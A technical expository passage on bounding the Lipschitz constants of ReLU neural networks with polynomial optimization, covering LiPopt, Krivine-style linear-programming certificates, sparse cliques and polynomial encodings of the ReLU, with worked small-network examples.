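# Polynomial optimization and moment hierarchies for bounding the Lipschitz constants of neural networks

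## What a Lipschitz constant measures and why it is hard to bound well

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest factor by which the function can magnify the distance between two inputs. If the constant is 3, changing the input by 0.1 changes the output by at most 0.3, whatever the starting point. The constant matters for neural networks because a very small change in a trained network's input can sharply change its output. For example, an imperceptible alteration to a photograph can change the label that an image classifier assigns. An upper bound on the Lipschitz constant is also an upper bound on this sensitivity.

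Latorre, Rolland and Cevher (2020), in *Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Neural Networks via Sparse Polynomial Optimization*, mention that the constant is also linked to how well a classifier performs on data outside its training set, and that the Wasserstein GAN, a method for training image generators, requires one of its two competing networks to have a constant of at most 1. Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, add that a constant of at most 1 keeps a learned model of a dynamical system stable when its output becomes its next input.

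A neural network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant called its bias, and applies a fixed nonlinear function, here the rectified linear unit (ReLU), $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max\{0,z\}$. The network's output is a weighted sum of the last layer's neurons. One output is enough for most purposes. A classifier produces one score per class, but the difference between any two scores is again a network with one output.

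For such a network $f$, the Lipschitz constant is the smallest $L$ for which

$$|f(x)-f(y)|\le L\,\|x-y\|$$

holds for all inputs $x$ and $y$. If $x$ and $y$ range over every possible input, the constant is global. If they range only over some region, usually a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around one input of interest, it is local, and it can be much smaller than the global one.

Suppose a classifier puts $x$ in one class when $f(x)$ is positive and in the other when $f(x)$ is negative, as in an experiment in *Semialgebraic Optimization for Lipschitz Constants of ReLU Networks* (Chen, Magron and colleagues, 2020). If $L$ is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of $f$ on the ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around $x_0$, and $|f(x_0)|$ is greater than $\varepsilon L$, then $f$ has the same sign throughout the ball, so the classifier puts every input in the ball in the same class.

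### Norms, dual norms and the gradient

The definition depends on the norm used to measure the distance $\|x-y\|$. The Euclidean norm is the straight-line length. The largest-coordinate norm, $\|x\|_\infty$, is the largest absolute value of any entry. *Optimal estimates for the $\ell^p$-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (Dirksen, Finke and colleagues, 2025) explains that this norm is often used for images because a small bound on it lets every pixel change by an amount too small to see. A third common choice is the sum of absolute values, $\|x\|_1$.

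Each norm on inputs comes with a dual norm for gradients. Take a linear function $f(x)=g^\top x$. Its Lipschitz constant is the largest change that a step $t$ of length at most 1 can produce, and the dual norm of $g$ is exactly this number:

$$\|g\|_*=\max_{\|t\|\le 1} g^\top t.$$

The Lipschitz constant of the linear function with gradient $g=(3,-4)$ depends on the norm used for its inputs. In the largest-coordinate norm, the unit step that increases the function most is $t=(1,-1)$, which gives a constant of 7, the sum of the absolute values of the entries of $g$. In the Euclidean norm the constant is 5, the length of $g$, and in the sum-of-absolute-values norm it is 4, the largest absolute value among the entries. A bound therefore means little unless the norm is stated.

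The linear result extends to nonlinear functions. If $f$ is differentiable on an open convex region, its Lipschitz constant there equals the supremum of the dual norm of its gradient. Latorre and colleagues start from this theorem. The Lipschitz constant is at most this supremum because, along the straight line from $x$ to $y$, the output changes no faster than the gradient's dual norm allows, so the total change is at most the supremum times the distance. Convexity ensures that the line stays inside the region. The constant is at least the supremum because, at any point in the region, a short enough step in the best direction $t$ brings the ratio of output change to input change as close as one likes to the gradient's dual norm at that point.

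A ReLU network has kinks where it is not differentiable, but it is piecewise linear. The input space splits into finitely many polyhedra, and the gradient is constant on each of them. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* adapts the argument to this case.

That 2025 paper cuts the segment from $x$ to $y$ at every kink, applies the linear bound to each part and adds up the bounds. The Lipschitz constant is therefore the largest dual norm among the gradients of the linear pieces. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks*, proved a more general version that covers several outputs and uses generalized gradients at the kinks.

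The chain rule supplies the gradient itself. Write $A_1,\dots,A_m$ for the weight matrices of the $m$ hidden layers and $c$ for the output weights. Away from the kinks,

$$\nabla f(x)=A_1^\top D_1\,A_2^\top D_2\cdots A_m^\top D_m\,c,$$

where each $D_i$ is a diagonal matrix with one entry per neuron of layer $i$: 1 if the neuron's input is positive (the neuron is on) and 0 if it is negative (the neuron is off). Reading from the right, one starts with $c$, sets the entries of the off neurons to zero, multiplies by the transposed weights and repeats. The list of which neurons are on and off is the activation pattern. With a single hidden layer the formula is simple, since each neuron that is on contributes its outgoing weight times its incoming weights, and the gradient is the sum.

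The biases do not appear in this formula and affect the constant only by determining which patterns some input produces. A network with 100 neurons has $2^{100}$ conceivable patterns, about $10^{30}$, which is too many to try, and computing the constant exactly is NP-hard even with one hidden layer.

### Three small networks

Three networks with one input and two neurons illustrate most of the difficulties. With a single input, all the norms above equal the absolute value, and the gradient is the slope.

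The ramp network is $f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x+1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$. It equals 0 up to $x=-1$, rises with slope 1 until $x=1$, and equals 2 from there on.

The dead-zone network $f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x-1)$ is 0 between $-1$ and $1$ and has slope 1 everywhere outside that interval.

The shifted-identity network $f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ equals $x-1$, so its slope is 1 everywhere. Its two neurons both have kinks at $x=1$, and these cancel.

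The steepest slope of each network is 1, so each has Lipschitz constant 1. Local constants can be lower. For example, the ramp network's local constant is 0 on the interval from 2 to 3. The table lists the weights and biases, and $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the on/off values of the two neurons.

| Network | Incoming weights | Biases | Outgoing weights | Slope by the chain rule | Patterns $(s_1,s_2)$ that occur away from kinks |
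|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp | $1,\ 1$ | $1,\ -1$ | $1,\ -1$ | $s_1-s_2$ | $(0,0),\ (1,0),\ (1,1)$ |
| Dead-zone | $1,\ -1$ | $-1,\ -1$ | $1,\ -1$ | $s_1+s_2$ | $(0,1),\ (0,0),\ (1,0)$ |
| Shifted-identity | $1,\ -1$ | $-1,\ 1$ | $1,\ -1$ | $s_1+s_2$ | $(0,1),\ (1,0)$ |

The dead-zone and shifted-identity networks have the same weights and differ in one bias. In either network, the chain rule would give a slope of 2 if both neurons were on at once, but no input away from the kinks turns both on.

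### The layer product

The oldest upper bound on a network's Lipschitz constant is the product of the operator norms of its weight matrices, which needs no optimization. If one function magnifies distances by at most $a$ and a second by at most $b$, applying one after the other magnifies them by at most $ab$. The ReLU has Lipschitz constant 1, and a weight matrix has a constant equal to its operator norm, which for Euclidean distances is its largest singular value. Kuang and colleagues call this product the trivial bound.

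For each of the three examples, the incoming weights form a column with two entries of size 1 and the outgoing weights a row of the same kind. Both have Euclidean norm $\sqrt2$, so the product is 2, twice the true constant. (Measuring the hidden layer by its largest coordinate instead gives $1\times 2$, which is no better.)

The product of norms is loose for different reasons in the two networks. In the ramp network, when both neurons are on, an increase in $x$ raises both equally, and the outgoing weights $1$ and $-1$ cancel the two increases. The product would be exact only if the hidden layer could move in the direction that the outgoing weights amplify most, which it cannot do here. In the dead-zone network the weights are aligned, and only the biases prevent the slope from reaching 2. A method that takes signs into account can therefore tighten the bound for the ramp network but may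 leave the bound for the dead-zone network unchanged.

This looseness grows with width. Kuang and colleagues build networks of $d$ neurons with outgoing weights that alternate between $-1$ and $1$, for which the product is $d$. The true constant is $d/2$ when the biases alternate between $1$ and $-1$, and 0 when all biases equal 1, because the neurons then cancel in pairs. For $d=2$, the network with alternating biases is the ramp network with its sign reversed.

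Rescaling the weights can loosen the bound further. Since $\mathrm{ReLU}(10z)=10\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$, we can write the ramp network as $\tfrac1{10}\mathrm{ReLU}(10x+10)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$. The function is the same, but the layer product is now 10.1, and a larger scaling factor can make it arbitrarily large.

How much the product overestimates the Lipschitz constant varies widely in practice. The earlier work that Kuang and colleagues review contains overestimates from a factor of about 100 to more than $10^{20}$, but such extreme factors don't occur in all networks. Their own test network had two hidden layers of 100 neurons and was trained on the MNIST images of handwritten digits. Its product was 26.78, and a semidefinite method lowered the bound to 17.88 in just under five minutes, so the product was at least about 1.5 times the true constant. Rescaling the neurons alone lowered the bound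 to 21.94 in half a minute, so a good part of the removable excess came from the neurons' scaling.

The certified radius is inversely proportional to the Lipschitz bound, so overestimating the constant shrinks the radius by the same factor. At $x=3$ the dead-zone network outputs 2. With the true constant of 1, the output must stay positive at every distance below 2. This radius cannot be larger, because the output reaches 0 at $x=1$. The layer product gives a certified radius of only 1.

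### Upper bounds and sampled estimates

The gradient norm at a particular input is much easier to compute. By the theorem above, the dual norm of the gradient at any input is at most the Lipschitz constant, so the largest value over many random inputs is a lower bound. Chen and colleagues compute this lower bound from 50,000 random points and use it as a check, because any upper bound below it must be wrong.

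Certification needs a number that is provably at least as large as the true constant, so a lower bound from sampling is not enough. If we draw ten inputs uniformly between $-10$ and $10$ for the ramp network, there is about a 35 percent chance that all of them miss the interval where the slope is 1, which makes the estimate 0. More samples quickly fix this example, but in an input space with hundreds of dimensions the steepest piece may be a tiny polyhedron, and no finite number of samples can rule that out. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) describes CLEVER, a method that fits a probability distribution to the sampled maxima and extrapolates to its end point. The result may be closer to the true constant, but it is a statistical estimate and is not guaranteed to be an upper or a lower bound. A provable upper bound requires reasoning about all inputs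 together.

### Optimization problems and relaxations

We can use optimization to reason about all inputs together. Solving an optimization problem means finding the largest or smallest value of a function, called the objective, over all points that satisfy given constraints. Four kinds of optimization problem are relevant here.

In a linear program the objective and all the constraints are linear. Solvers handle very large ones reliably.

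In a semidefinite program, the unknowns form a symmetric matrix $M$. The objective and constraints are linear in its entries, and $M$ must be positive semidefinite, meaning that $v^\top M v\ge 0$ for every vector $v$. This condition can express curved constraints. For example, the matrix $\begin{pmatrix}1&a\\a&b\end{pmatrix}$ is positive semidefinite exactly when $b\ge a^2$, which no finite list of linear inequalities can express. Algorithms solve semidefinite programs efficiently in theory, but the time and memory they need grow steeply with the size of the matrix.

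The mixed-integer programs used here are linear programs in which some variables must be whole numbers, typically 0 or 1. A 0-or-1 variable can represent whether a neuron is on or off. The solving time can grow exponentially with the number of whole-number variables.

A polynomial optimization problem (POP) has a polynomial objective and polynomial equality and inequality constraints. These constraints can encode on/off choices, because $s(s-1)=0$ holds only for $s=0$ and $s=1$. POPs are NP-hard in general, so writing a problem as a POP does not by itself make it easier.

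The Lipschitz problem takes this form almost by itself. The dual norm is already a maximum over steps $t$, so for one hidden layer with weights $A$ the task is to maximize

$$t^\top A^\top \mathrm{diag}(s)\,c$$

over steps $t$ with $\|t\|\le 1$ and over the patterns $s$ that occur. This is a polynomial of degree 2 in $t$ and $s$, and each further hidden layer raises the degree by one. For the largest-coordinate norm, the condition on $t$ is simply $t_k^2\le 1$ for every coordinate.

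A relaxation replaces a hard problem with an easier one that allows every point of the original and possibly others. Maximizing over a larger set cannot lower the maximum, so a relaxation of the Lipschitz problem always gives a valid upper bound. For the dead-zone network, the exact problem is to maximize $s_1+s_2$ over the three patterns in the table, and the maximum is 1. Dropping the biases also allows the pattern $(1,1)$, which raises the maximum to 2.

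### How the methods relate

The methods that improve on the layer product all bound the same quantity, the largest gradient norm. They differ in how they describe the slopes neurons may take and in how they relax the resulting problem.

LiPopt, the method of Latorre and colleagues, lets every slope be any number between 0 and 1, with no link to the input, and bounds the resulting polynomial with linear programs. Chen and colleagues keep the link by using polynomial constraints to tie each slope to the sign of that neuron's input, biases included, and they compute the bound with semidefinite programs. LipSDP, which Fazlyab and co-authors published in 2019, is a semidefinite program for the Euclidean norm. It compares two inputs directly instead of working with the gradient, and it uses only the fact that a ReLU's average slope between two points lies between 0 and 1. It ignores biases, so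 its bound on the dead-zone network cannot go below 2, and neither can LiPopt's. LipMIP, the mixed-integer program of Jordan and Dimakis, describes the on/off choices exactly on a bounded region and needs no relaxation if the solver finishes. That can take exponential time, but a solver that stops early still returns a valid upper bound.

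## Free neuron slopes and linear-programming certificates: LiPopt

LiPopt first treats every neuron's slope as a variable independent of the network's input, which turns the gradient norm into a polynomial on a simple set. It then uses a linear program to search for an algebraic identity that proves an upper bound on this polynomial. Both steps can loosen the bound.

### The norm-gradient polynomial

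In the chain-rule formula for the gradient, Latorre and colleagues replace the slopes of layer $i$ with a vector of free variables $s_i$. With the dual norm written as a maximum over steps $t$, this gives for $m$ hidden layers

$$L\le\max\Big\{t^\top A_1^\top \mathrm{diag}(s_1)\,A_2^\top \mathrm{diag}(s_2)\cdots A_m^\top\mathrm{diag}(s_m)\,c\;:\;0\le s_i\le 1,\ \|t\|\le 1\Big\}.$$

They call the objective the norm-gradient polynomial. When expanded, it has one term for each path from an input coordinate to a neuron in the last hidden layer. The term's coefficient is the product of the weights along the path, including the output weight, and its variables are the $t$ of the input coordinate and the $s$ of each neuron on the path. Each term therefore has degree $m+1$, which is the network's depth $d$, counting the output weights as a layer. No variable occurs twice in a term, so the polynomial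 is linear in each variable separately.

For the largest-coordinate norm, the substitution $r=(t+1)/2$ maps the coordinates of $t$ to $[0,1]$ also, so the problem becomes maximizing a polynomial over a cube. The Euclidean norm replaces the separate conditions on the coordinates of $t$ with the single inequality $\|t\|^2\le1$, which is still polynomial. Latorre and colleagues work out only the largest-coordinate case.

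Their derivation differentiates the network and so assumes a smooth activation function, such as the exponential linear unit, whose slope stays between 0 and 1. This leaves out the ReLU. The bound nevertheless holds for ReLU networks, as Wang, Prakriya and Jha (2022) show in *A Quantitative Geometric Approach to Neural-Network Smoothness*. One of their two arguments needs no derivatives. For any numbers $a$ and $b$, the difference $\mathrm{ReLU}(a)-\mathrm{ReLU}(b)$ equals $v(a-b)$ for some $v$ between 0 and 1. Applying this to every neuron, layer by layer, gives

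$$f(x)-f(y)=c^\top D_m A_m\cdots D_1A_1\,(x-y),$$

where the diagonal entries of each $D_i$ lie between 0 and 1. The output change is then at most the maximum above times $\|x-y\|$, whether or not a kink lies between $x$ and $y$.

### The formal Lipschitz constant

Wang and colleagues call the maximum of the norm-gradient polynomial over all free slopes the formal Lipschitz constant. Because the polynomial is linear in each slope, it reaches its maximum at a point where every slope is 0 or 1. The formal constant is therefore the largest gradient norm over all activation patterns, including those that no input produces.

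For the ramp network the objective is $t(s_1-s_2)$, and the four patterns give slopes 0, 1, $-1$ and 0. The formal constant is 1, equal to the true one. The pattern $(0,1)$ never occurs in this network, but it doesn't raise the formal constant because its slope is no steeper than that of $(1,0)$. For the dead-zone and shifted-identity networks the objective is $t(s_1+s_2)$, and the formal constant is 2, twice the true one, because the maximum is reached at the impossible pattern $(1,1)$.

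The formal constant is the largest Lipschitz constant that a ReLU network with the given weights can have under any choice of biases. This is because, for any pattern, some biases make every neuron's input at $x=0$ positive or negative as the pattern requires. No method that ignores the biases can therefore guarantee a smaller number. For example, with both biases equal to 1, the dead-zone network becomes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, which has slope 2 between $-1$ and 1.

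Freeing the slopes may not loosen the bound. If a network has one hidden layer and the incoming weight vectors of its neurons are linearly independent, then for any choice of pre-activation values, some network input produces them. Every slope pattern then occurs, so the formal constant equals the global constant. Linear independence requires at least as many inputs as neurons, so the dead-zone network, with two neurons and one input, does not meet this condition.

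Wang and colleagues trained small networks on MNIST, whose images have 784 pixels, and computed their formal constants by trying every activation pattern. In the largest-coordinate norm, the constants were 134.76 for 8 hidden neurons and 175.24 for 16. The largest gradient norms among 200,000 random inputs matched these values to two decimals. The true constant lies between the sampled and formal values, so all three agree to that precision.

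In deeper networks, the formal constant can exceed the true Lipschitz constant because the inputs of later layers are outputs of earlier ones and cannot take arbitrary values. For example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(-\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-1)$ is zero everywhere because its second neuron never switches on, so its true constant is 0, but its formal constant is 1. Wang and colleagues leave open how large the gap is for trained networks with several hidden layers.

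### Narrower intervals on a region

On a bounded region, many neurons cannot switch between active and inactive. Latorre and colleagues use this to bound local Lipschitz constants. They first compute lower and upper bounds on each neuron's input over the region, which takes about as much computation as evaluating the network once. They then use these bounds to narrow the range of slopes each neuron can take.

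The simplest way to get such bounds is interval arithmetic. Over an $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around $x_0$, a first-layer neuron with weights $a$ and bias $b$ has an input between $a^\top x_0+b-\varepsilon\|a\|_1$ and $a^\top x_0+b+\varepsilon\|a\|_1$. Applying the ReLU to both ends bounds the neuron's output. The same calculation can be repeated for the next layer using these output intervals. The smallest possible sum there uses the lower ends for positive weights and the upper ends for negative weights.

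For a ReLU, the slope is 1 if the lower bound is positive, 0 if the upper bound is negative, and otherwise free between 0 and 1. Fast-Lip, a 2018 method that Luo and colleagues review, uses the same three cases but bounds each coordinate of the gradient separately, whereas LiPopt bounds the coordinates jointly because they share the same slope variables. For smooth activations, the slope interval $[l,u]$ can lie strictly inside $[0,1]$. The substitution $\tilde s=(s-l)/(u-l)$ rescales it to $[0,1]$ when $l<u$, and the slope is a constant when $l=u$.

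On the interval from 2 to 4, the dead-zone network's first neuron receives values between 1 and 3 and its second receives values between $-5$ and $-3$. Both slopes are then fixed, and the bound is exactly 1. On the interval from $-2$ to 2, each neuron receives values between $-3$ and 1, so both slopes stay free and the bound returns to 2, although the true local constant is 1. The bound is loose because it uses a separate interval for each neuron and ignores that the two are never active together. Similarly, the bound for the shifted-identity network is 1, the exact value, on any interval that avoids its kinks at $x=1$, and 2 on any interval with this point in its interior.

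Narrow intervals thus help most for small regions, where few neurons can switch. In experiments on random networks, Latorre and colleagues found local bounds clearly below the global one, which gives larger certified radii.

### Krivine's certificate

Wang and colleagues proved that computing the formal Lipschitz constant, like computing the true one, is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer. LiPopt therefore computes an upper bound on the formal constant.

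Let $x$ collect all the variables, now rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let $p$ be the norm-gradient polynomial. A number $\lambda$ is an upper bound on $p$ exactly when $\lambda-p$ is nonnegative on the cube. To prove this, one can write $\lambda-p$ as a sum of terms that are obviously nonnegative there. Each variable $x_j$ and its complement $1-x_j$ are nonnegative on the cube, and so is every product of such factors:

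$$h_{\alpha\beta}(x)=\prod_{j}x_j^{\alpha_j}(1-x_j)^{\beta_j}.$$

If $\lambda-p=\sum c_{\alpha\beta}h_{\alpha\beta}$ with nonnegative weights $c_{\alpha\beta}$, then $\lambda$ is immediately an upper bound on $p$ over the cube. Conversely, Krivine proved in 1964 that if $\lambda-p$ is strictly positive on the cube, it can be written as a sum of finitely many such products with positive weights.

The theorem gives no bound on the degree of these products. LiPopt fixes a maximum degree $k$ and finds the smallest $\lambda$ that products of degree at most $k$ can certify. The list of products is then finite and known in advance, so the only unknowns are $\lambda$ and the weights $c_{\alpha\beta}$. Two polynomials are equal when the coefficients of every monomial agree, and each of these conditions is a linear equation in the unknowns. Minimizing $\lambda$ subject to these equations and $c_{\alpha\beta}\ge0$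 is a linear program, whose optimal value is called LiPopt-$k$.

The LiPopt-$k$ bounds converge to the formal constant as $k$ grows. They never get worse, because any certificate of degree $k$ is also allowed at degree $k+1$. When $k$ is smaller than the depth $d$, the program usually has no solution, since products of low degree cannot reproduce the highest terms of $p$. A network with three hidden layers, for example, usually needs certificates of degree at least 4 to get any bound.

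### The ramp network, worked in full

The ramp network has the variables $r$, $s_1$ and $s_2$, and its norm-gradient polynomial is $(2r-1)(s_1-s_2)$. Three variables and their complements give 28 products of degree at most 2, counting the constant 1. Four of them are enough. With weights $w_1,\dots,w_4$ the program must satisfy

$$\lambda-(2r-1)(s_1-s_2)=w_1\,r(1-s_1)+w_2\,rs_2+w_3\,(1-r)s_1+w_4\,(1-r)(1-s_2).$$

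Multiplying out both sides gives six equations.

| Monomial | Coefficient on the left | Coefficient on the right |
|---|---|---|
| $1$ | $\lambda$ | $w_4$ |
| $r$ | $0$ | $w_1-w_4$ |
| $s_1$ | $1$ | $w_3$ |
| $s_2$ | $-1$ | $-w_4$ |
| $rs_1$ | $-2$ | $-w_1-w_3$ |
| $rs_2$ | $2$ | $w_2+w_4$ |

The only solution sets all four weights and $\lambda$ to 1. The result is the identity

$$1-(2r-1)(s_1-s_2)=r(1-s_1)+rs_2+(1-r)s_1+(1-r)(1-s_2).$$

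This certificate can be checked by hand and proves that the ramp network's Lipschitz constant is at most 1. No certificate of any degree can give a smaller bound, because at $r=1$, $s_1=1$, $s_2=0$ all four products vanish and the polynomial equals 1. LiPopt-2 is therefore exact for this network, while the layer product gives a bound of 2.

The dead-zone network has an equally short certificate for the value 2:

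$$2-(2r-1)(s_1+s_2)=r\big[(1-s_1)+(1-s_2)\big]+(1-r)\big[2+s_1+s_2\big].$$

Here too, raising the degree $k$ cannot lower the bound below 2, since the polynomial reaches 2 at $r=s_1=s_2=1$. The whole excess comes from the first step of LiPopt, and raising $k$ tightens only the second.

For any network with one input and one hidden layer, LiPopt-2 equals the formal constant. If $\sigma$ denotes the slope as a linear function of the $s_j$, then $\lambda-p=r(\lambda-\sigma)+(1-r)(\lambda+\sigma)$. When $\lambda$ is the formal constant, $\lambda-\sigma$ and $\lambda+\sigma$ are nonnegative on the cube. Since both are linear, each is a nonnegative combination of the $s_j$, their complements $1-s_j$ and the constant 1.

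### Where degree 2 falls short

With more inputs, LiPopt-2 can exceed the formal constant. A network with three inputs and three neurons is enough to show this:

$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_3)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_3-x_1).$$

It computes the largest input minus the smallest, so its Lipschitz constant in the largest-coordinate norm is 2. Its formal constant is also 2, because the gradient has one entry 1 and one entry $-1$ when one or two neurons are on, and is zero when all three are on. The norm-gradient polynomial is $p=2\big[s_1(r_1-r_2)+s_2(r_2-r_3)+s_3(r_3-r_1)\big]$.

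LiPopt-2 gives 3. To see why it cannot go lower, suppose that every variable is 1 half of the time and 0 otherwise, that $s_1$ always equals $r_1$ and always differs from $r_2$, that $s_2$ and $s_3$ are related in the same way to their own two inputs, and that all other pairs are independent. Every product of at most two factors then has a nonnegative average. Averaging both sides of a degree-2 certificate therefore shows that $\lambda$ is at least the average of $p$, which is 3 because each of the three neurons contributes 1.

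The imagined behaviour is impossible, since it requires $r_1\ne r_2$, $r_2\ne r_3$ and $r_3\ne r_1$ for three variables that take only two values. Products of two factors look at only two variables at a time and cannot detect the contradiction. Products of three factors can, and degree 3 certifies the exact value:

$$\begin{aligned}2-p={}&2\big[r_1r_2r_3+(1-r_1)(1-r_2)(1-r_3)\big]\\&+2\sum_{i=1}^{3}\big[(1-s_i)\,r_i(1-r_{i+1})+s_i(1-r_i)\,r_{i+1}\big],\end{aligned}$$

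where $r_4$ means $r_1$.

The averaging argument extends to every network with one hidden layer. Let each $s_j$ agree with $r_k$ when the weight product $c_ja_{jk}$ is positive and differ from it when the product is negative, where $a_{jk}$ is the weight from input $k$ to neuron $j$. Then LiPopt-2 is at least half of $\sum_{j,k}|c_ja_{jk}|$, however much the weights cancel. This loosens the bound most for dense networks with weights of mixed sign. On the 16-neuron MNIST network of Wang and colleagues, for instance, LiPopt-2 was 48 percent above the formal constant.

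For general polynomials, the bound may not be exact at any degree. The polynomial $(x-\tfrac12)^2$ has minimum 0 on the interval from 0 to 1, but every product of $x$ and $1-x$ is positive at $x=\tfrac12$, so no certificate can prove the bound 0 exactly. Lasserre, Toh and Yang (2015) note in *A bounded degree SOS hierarchy for polynomial optimization* that the linear programs have this defect for most convex problems.

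No term of the norm-gradient polynomial repeats a variable. *Handelman's hierarchy for the maximum stable set problem* (Laurent and Sun, 2013) shows that for such polynomials in $n$ variables on a cube, degree $n$ is always exact and products with repeated factors are never needed. The certificate that proves this has one product for each corner of the cube, weighted by the value of $\lambda-p$ at that corner. Writing it down amounts to listing all $2^n$ corners, so the guarantee is of little practical use for a network with hundreds of variables.

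Lasserre and colleagues found that the linear programs also become ill-conditioned at high degrees, so small rounding errors can change the solution a great deal. To fix this, they add a sum of squares of polynomials, of a fixed degree chosen by the user, to the weighted products. The problem becomes a semidefinite program whose matrix does not grow with $k$, and setting the degree of the sum of squares to 0 recovers the linear program. *A Bounded Degree SOS Plus SONC Hierarchy for Polynomial Optimization* (2026) extends this approach with another class of nonnegative polynomials.

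### The size of the linear programs

With $n$ variables there are $2n$ factors and $\binom{2n+k}{k}$ products of degree at most $k$, a number that grows like $n^k$. A network for MNIST with one hidden layer of 100 neurons has $784+100=884$ variables. Latorre and colleagues count about 1.5 million products for degree 2 and 930 million for degree 3. Commercial solvers handle linear programs with millions of unknowns, but a program with close to a billion is much harder to solve.

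Most of these products are unnecessary. The ramp certificate contains no product of $s_1$ with $s_2$, and the norm-gradient polynomial of a network with one hidden layer has no term with two slopes. Latorre and colleagues take advantage of this by using a sparse form of Krivine's theorem.

### Cliques and the running intersection property

The sparse theorem comes from *Sparse-BSOS* (Weisser, Lasserre and Toh, 2016). It requires groups of variables, called cliques, that together contain every variable. The polynomial $p$ must split into a sum $p_1+p_2+\cdots$ in which each $p_i$ uses variables from only one clique. The certificate then uses only products whose factors all come from a single clique.

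The theorem also requires the running intersection property, which means that the cliques can be ordered so that the variables each clique shares with the earlier cliques all lie in a single earlier clique. Under this condition, if $\lambda-p$ is strictly positive on the cube, a sparse certificate of some finite degree exists.

Weisser and colleagues explain the running intersection property through probability. Suppose that each clique has a probability distribution over its own variables, and that any two of these distributions agree on the variables they share. The property guarantees that there is a joint distribution over all variables whose marginals are the clique distributions. Without the property, such a joint distribution may not exist.

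LiPopt builds its cliques from a graph with one node for each input coordinate and each hidden neuron, and an arrow between two nodes wherever the weight connecting them is nonzero. Each neuron in the last hidden layer has one clique, which contains that neuron and every node with a path to it. Each term of the norm-gradient polynomial corresponds to a path ending at one neuron in the last hidden layer, so the polynomial splits across the cliques as required.

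The ramp network has the cliques $\{r,s_1\}$ and $\{r,s_2\}$, which share only $r$, so the running intersection property holds. The certificate found above is already sparse, with two of its products in each clique.

In a dense network, where no weight is zero, each clique consists of all inputs, all neurons of the earlier hidden layers and one neuron of the last hidden layer. Any two cliques therefore share exactly the inputs and the earlier hidden layers, all of which are in the first clique. Latorre and colleagues use this to prove that dense networks always satisfy the property.

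### What sparsity saves

The number of products grows linearly with the number of cliques but like the $k$-th power of the clique size, so the savings from the sparse version depend on the architecture. The following table gives the growth rates from Latorre and colleagues, where $d$ is the depth, $n$ the total number of variables, $n_{\text{last}}$ the number of neurons in the last hidden layer, and $q$ the largest number of incoming connections of any neuron.

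| Network | Size of the largest clique | Products of degree at most $k$ |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | $n-n_{\text{last}}+1$ | order $n\,(n-n_{\text{last}}+1)^{k-1}$ |
| Pruned, at most $q$ connections per neuron | order $q^{d}$ | order $n_{\text{last}}\,q^{dk}$ |
| Convolutional, for images | order $d^3$ | order $n_{\text{last}}\,d^{3k}$ |

The estimate for pruned networks assumes that paths never meet on the way back to the input. Neurons often share inputs, so the actual cliques can be much smaller than estimated.

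A convolutional neuron is connected only to a small patch of the previous layer, and neighbouring neurons have overlapping patches. With three-by-three patches and one channel per layer, a neuron in the second hidden layer depends on 9 neurons in the first and on 25 input pixels. Its clique therefore has 1 + 9 + 25 = 35 variables, however large the image is. The clique is shaped like a pyramid whose base widens by the same amount with each layer, so its size grows cubically with depth.

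For dense networks the saving can be small. With 784 inputs and 100 neurons, each path clique contains all 784 input variables. There are already about 645 million products of inputs alone at degree 3, so the path cliques remove only a few percent of the total. Splitting the same polynomial by input instead gives 784 cliques, each with one input and all 100 slopes. These cliques also satisfy the running intersection property, and they leave about 34 million products at degree 3. The two groupings can give different bounds at the same degree, but both are valid and converge to the formal constant.

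In practice, LiPopt has depended on networks with few connections. Latorre and colleagues removed 95 percent of the weights from their trained network, which had hidden layers of 300 and 100 neurons. The test accuracy did not change, and they could then run degrees 3 and 4. Wang and colleagues kept all the weights and estimated that degree 3 would take at least 200 hours for a network with only 8 hidden neurons. They tried all 256 activation patterns of that network in less than a tenth of a second.

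### When the running intersection property fails

Pruning shrinks the cliques but can destroy the running intersection property. The bound is then still valid, because the certificate is still an identity with nonnegative terms, but the bounds are no longer guaranteed to converge to the formal constant as the degree rises.

The network that computes the largest input minus the smallest shows how much this can matter. Each of its neurons has two inputs, so the path cliques are $\{r_1,r_2,s_1\}$, $\{r_2,r_3,s_2\}$ and $\{r_3,r_1,s_3\}$. In any order, the last clique shares one input with each of the other two, and neither of those contains both shared inputs.

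The averaging argument now works for every degree. Within one clique, $s_1=r_1$ and $s_1\ne r_2$ can both hold, so every product from that clique has a nonnegative average, whatever its degree. Two cliques share only one input, which is 1 half of the time in both, so their averages are consistent. The sparse bound is therefore 3 at every degree from 2 up, while the formal constant is 2. The dense certificate of degree 3 can do better because it contains $r_1r_2r_3$ and $(1-r_1)(1-r_2)(1-r_3)$, and no path clique contains all three inputs.

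Enlarging the cliques always restores the property, as Weisser and colleagues point out, but in the worst case this leaves a single clique with all the variables, which saves nothing. The standard procedure draws a graph joining any two variables that occur in the same term, adds edges until every cycle of four or more variables has a shortcut, and takes the maximal fully connected groups as cliques. For the three-neuron network, joining the three inputs to one another is enough, which adds the clique $\{r_1,r_2,r_3\}$. Every product in the degree-3 certificate then lies in some clique, and the sparse bound drops from 3 to 2.

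## Describing ReLU networks exactly with polynomials

LiPopt ignores the connection between its slope variables and the network's input. Chen and colleagues restore it by adding the input and the hidden values as variables and linking them to the slopes with polynomial constraints.

### The ReLU and its slope as polynomial constraints

Let $z$ be the number a neuron receives and $y$ the number it passes on. Then $y=\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ holds exactly when

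$$y(y-z)=0,\qquad y\ge z,\qquad y\ge 0.$$

The equation leaves two candidates, $y=0$ and $y=z$, and the inequalities select the larger. Earlier work on certifying classifiers had already used this description. Chen and colleagues contributed a matching one for the slope $u$:

$$u(u-1)=0,\qquad \left(u-\tfrac12\right)z\ge 0.$$

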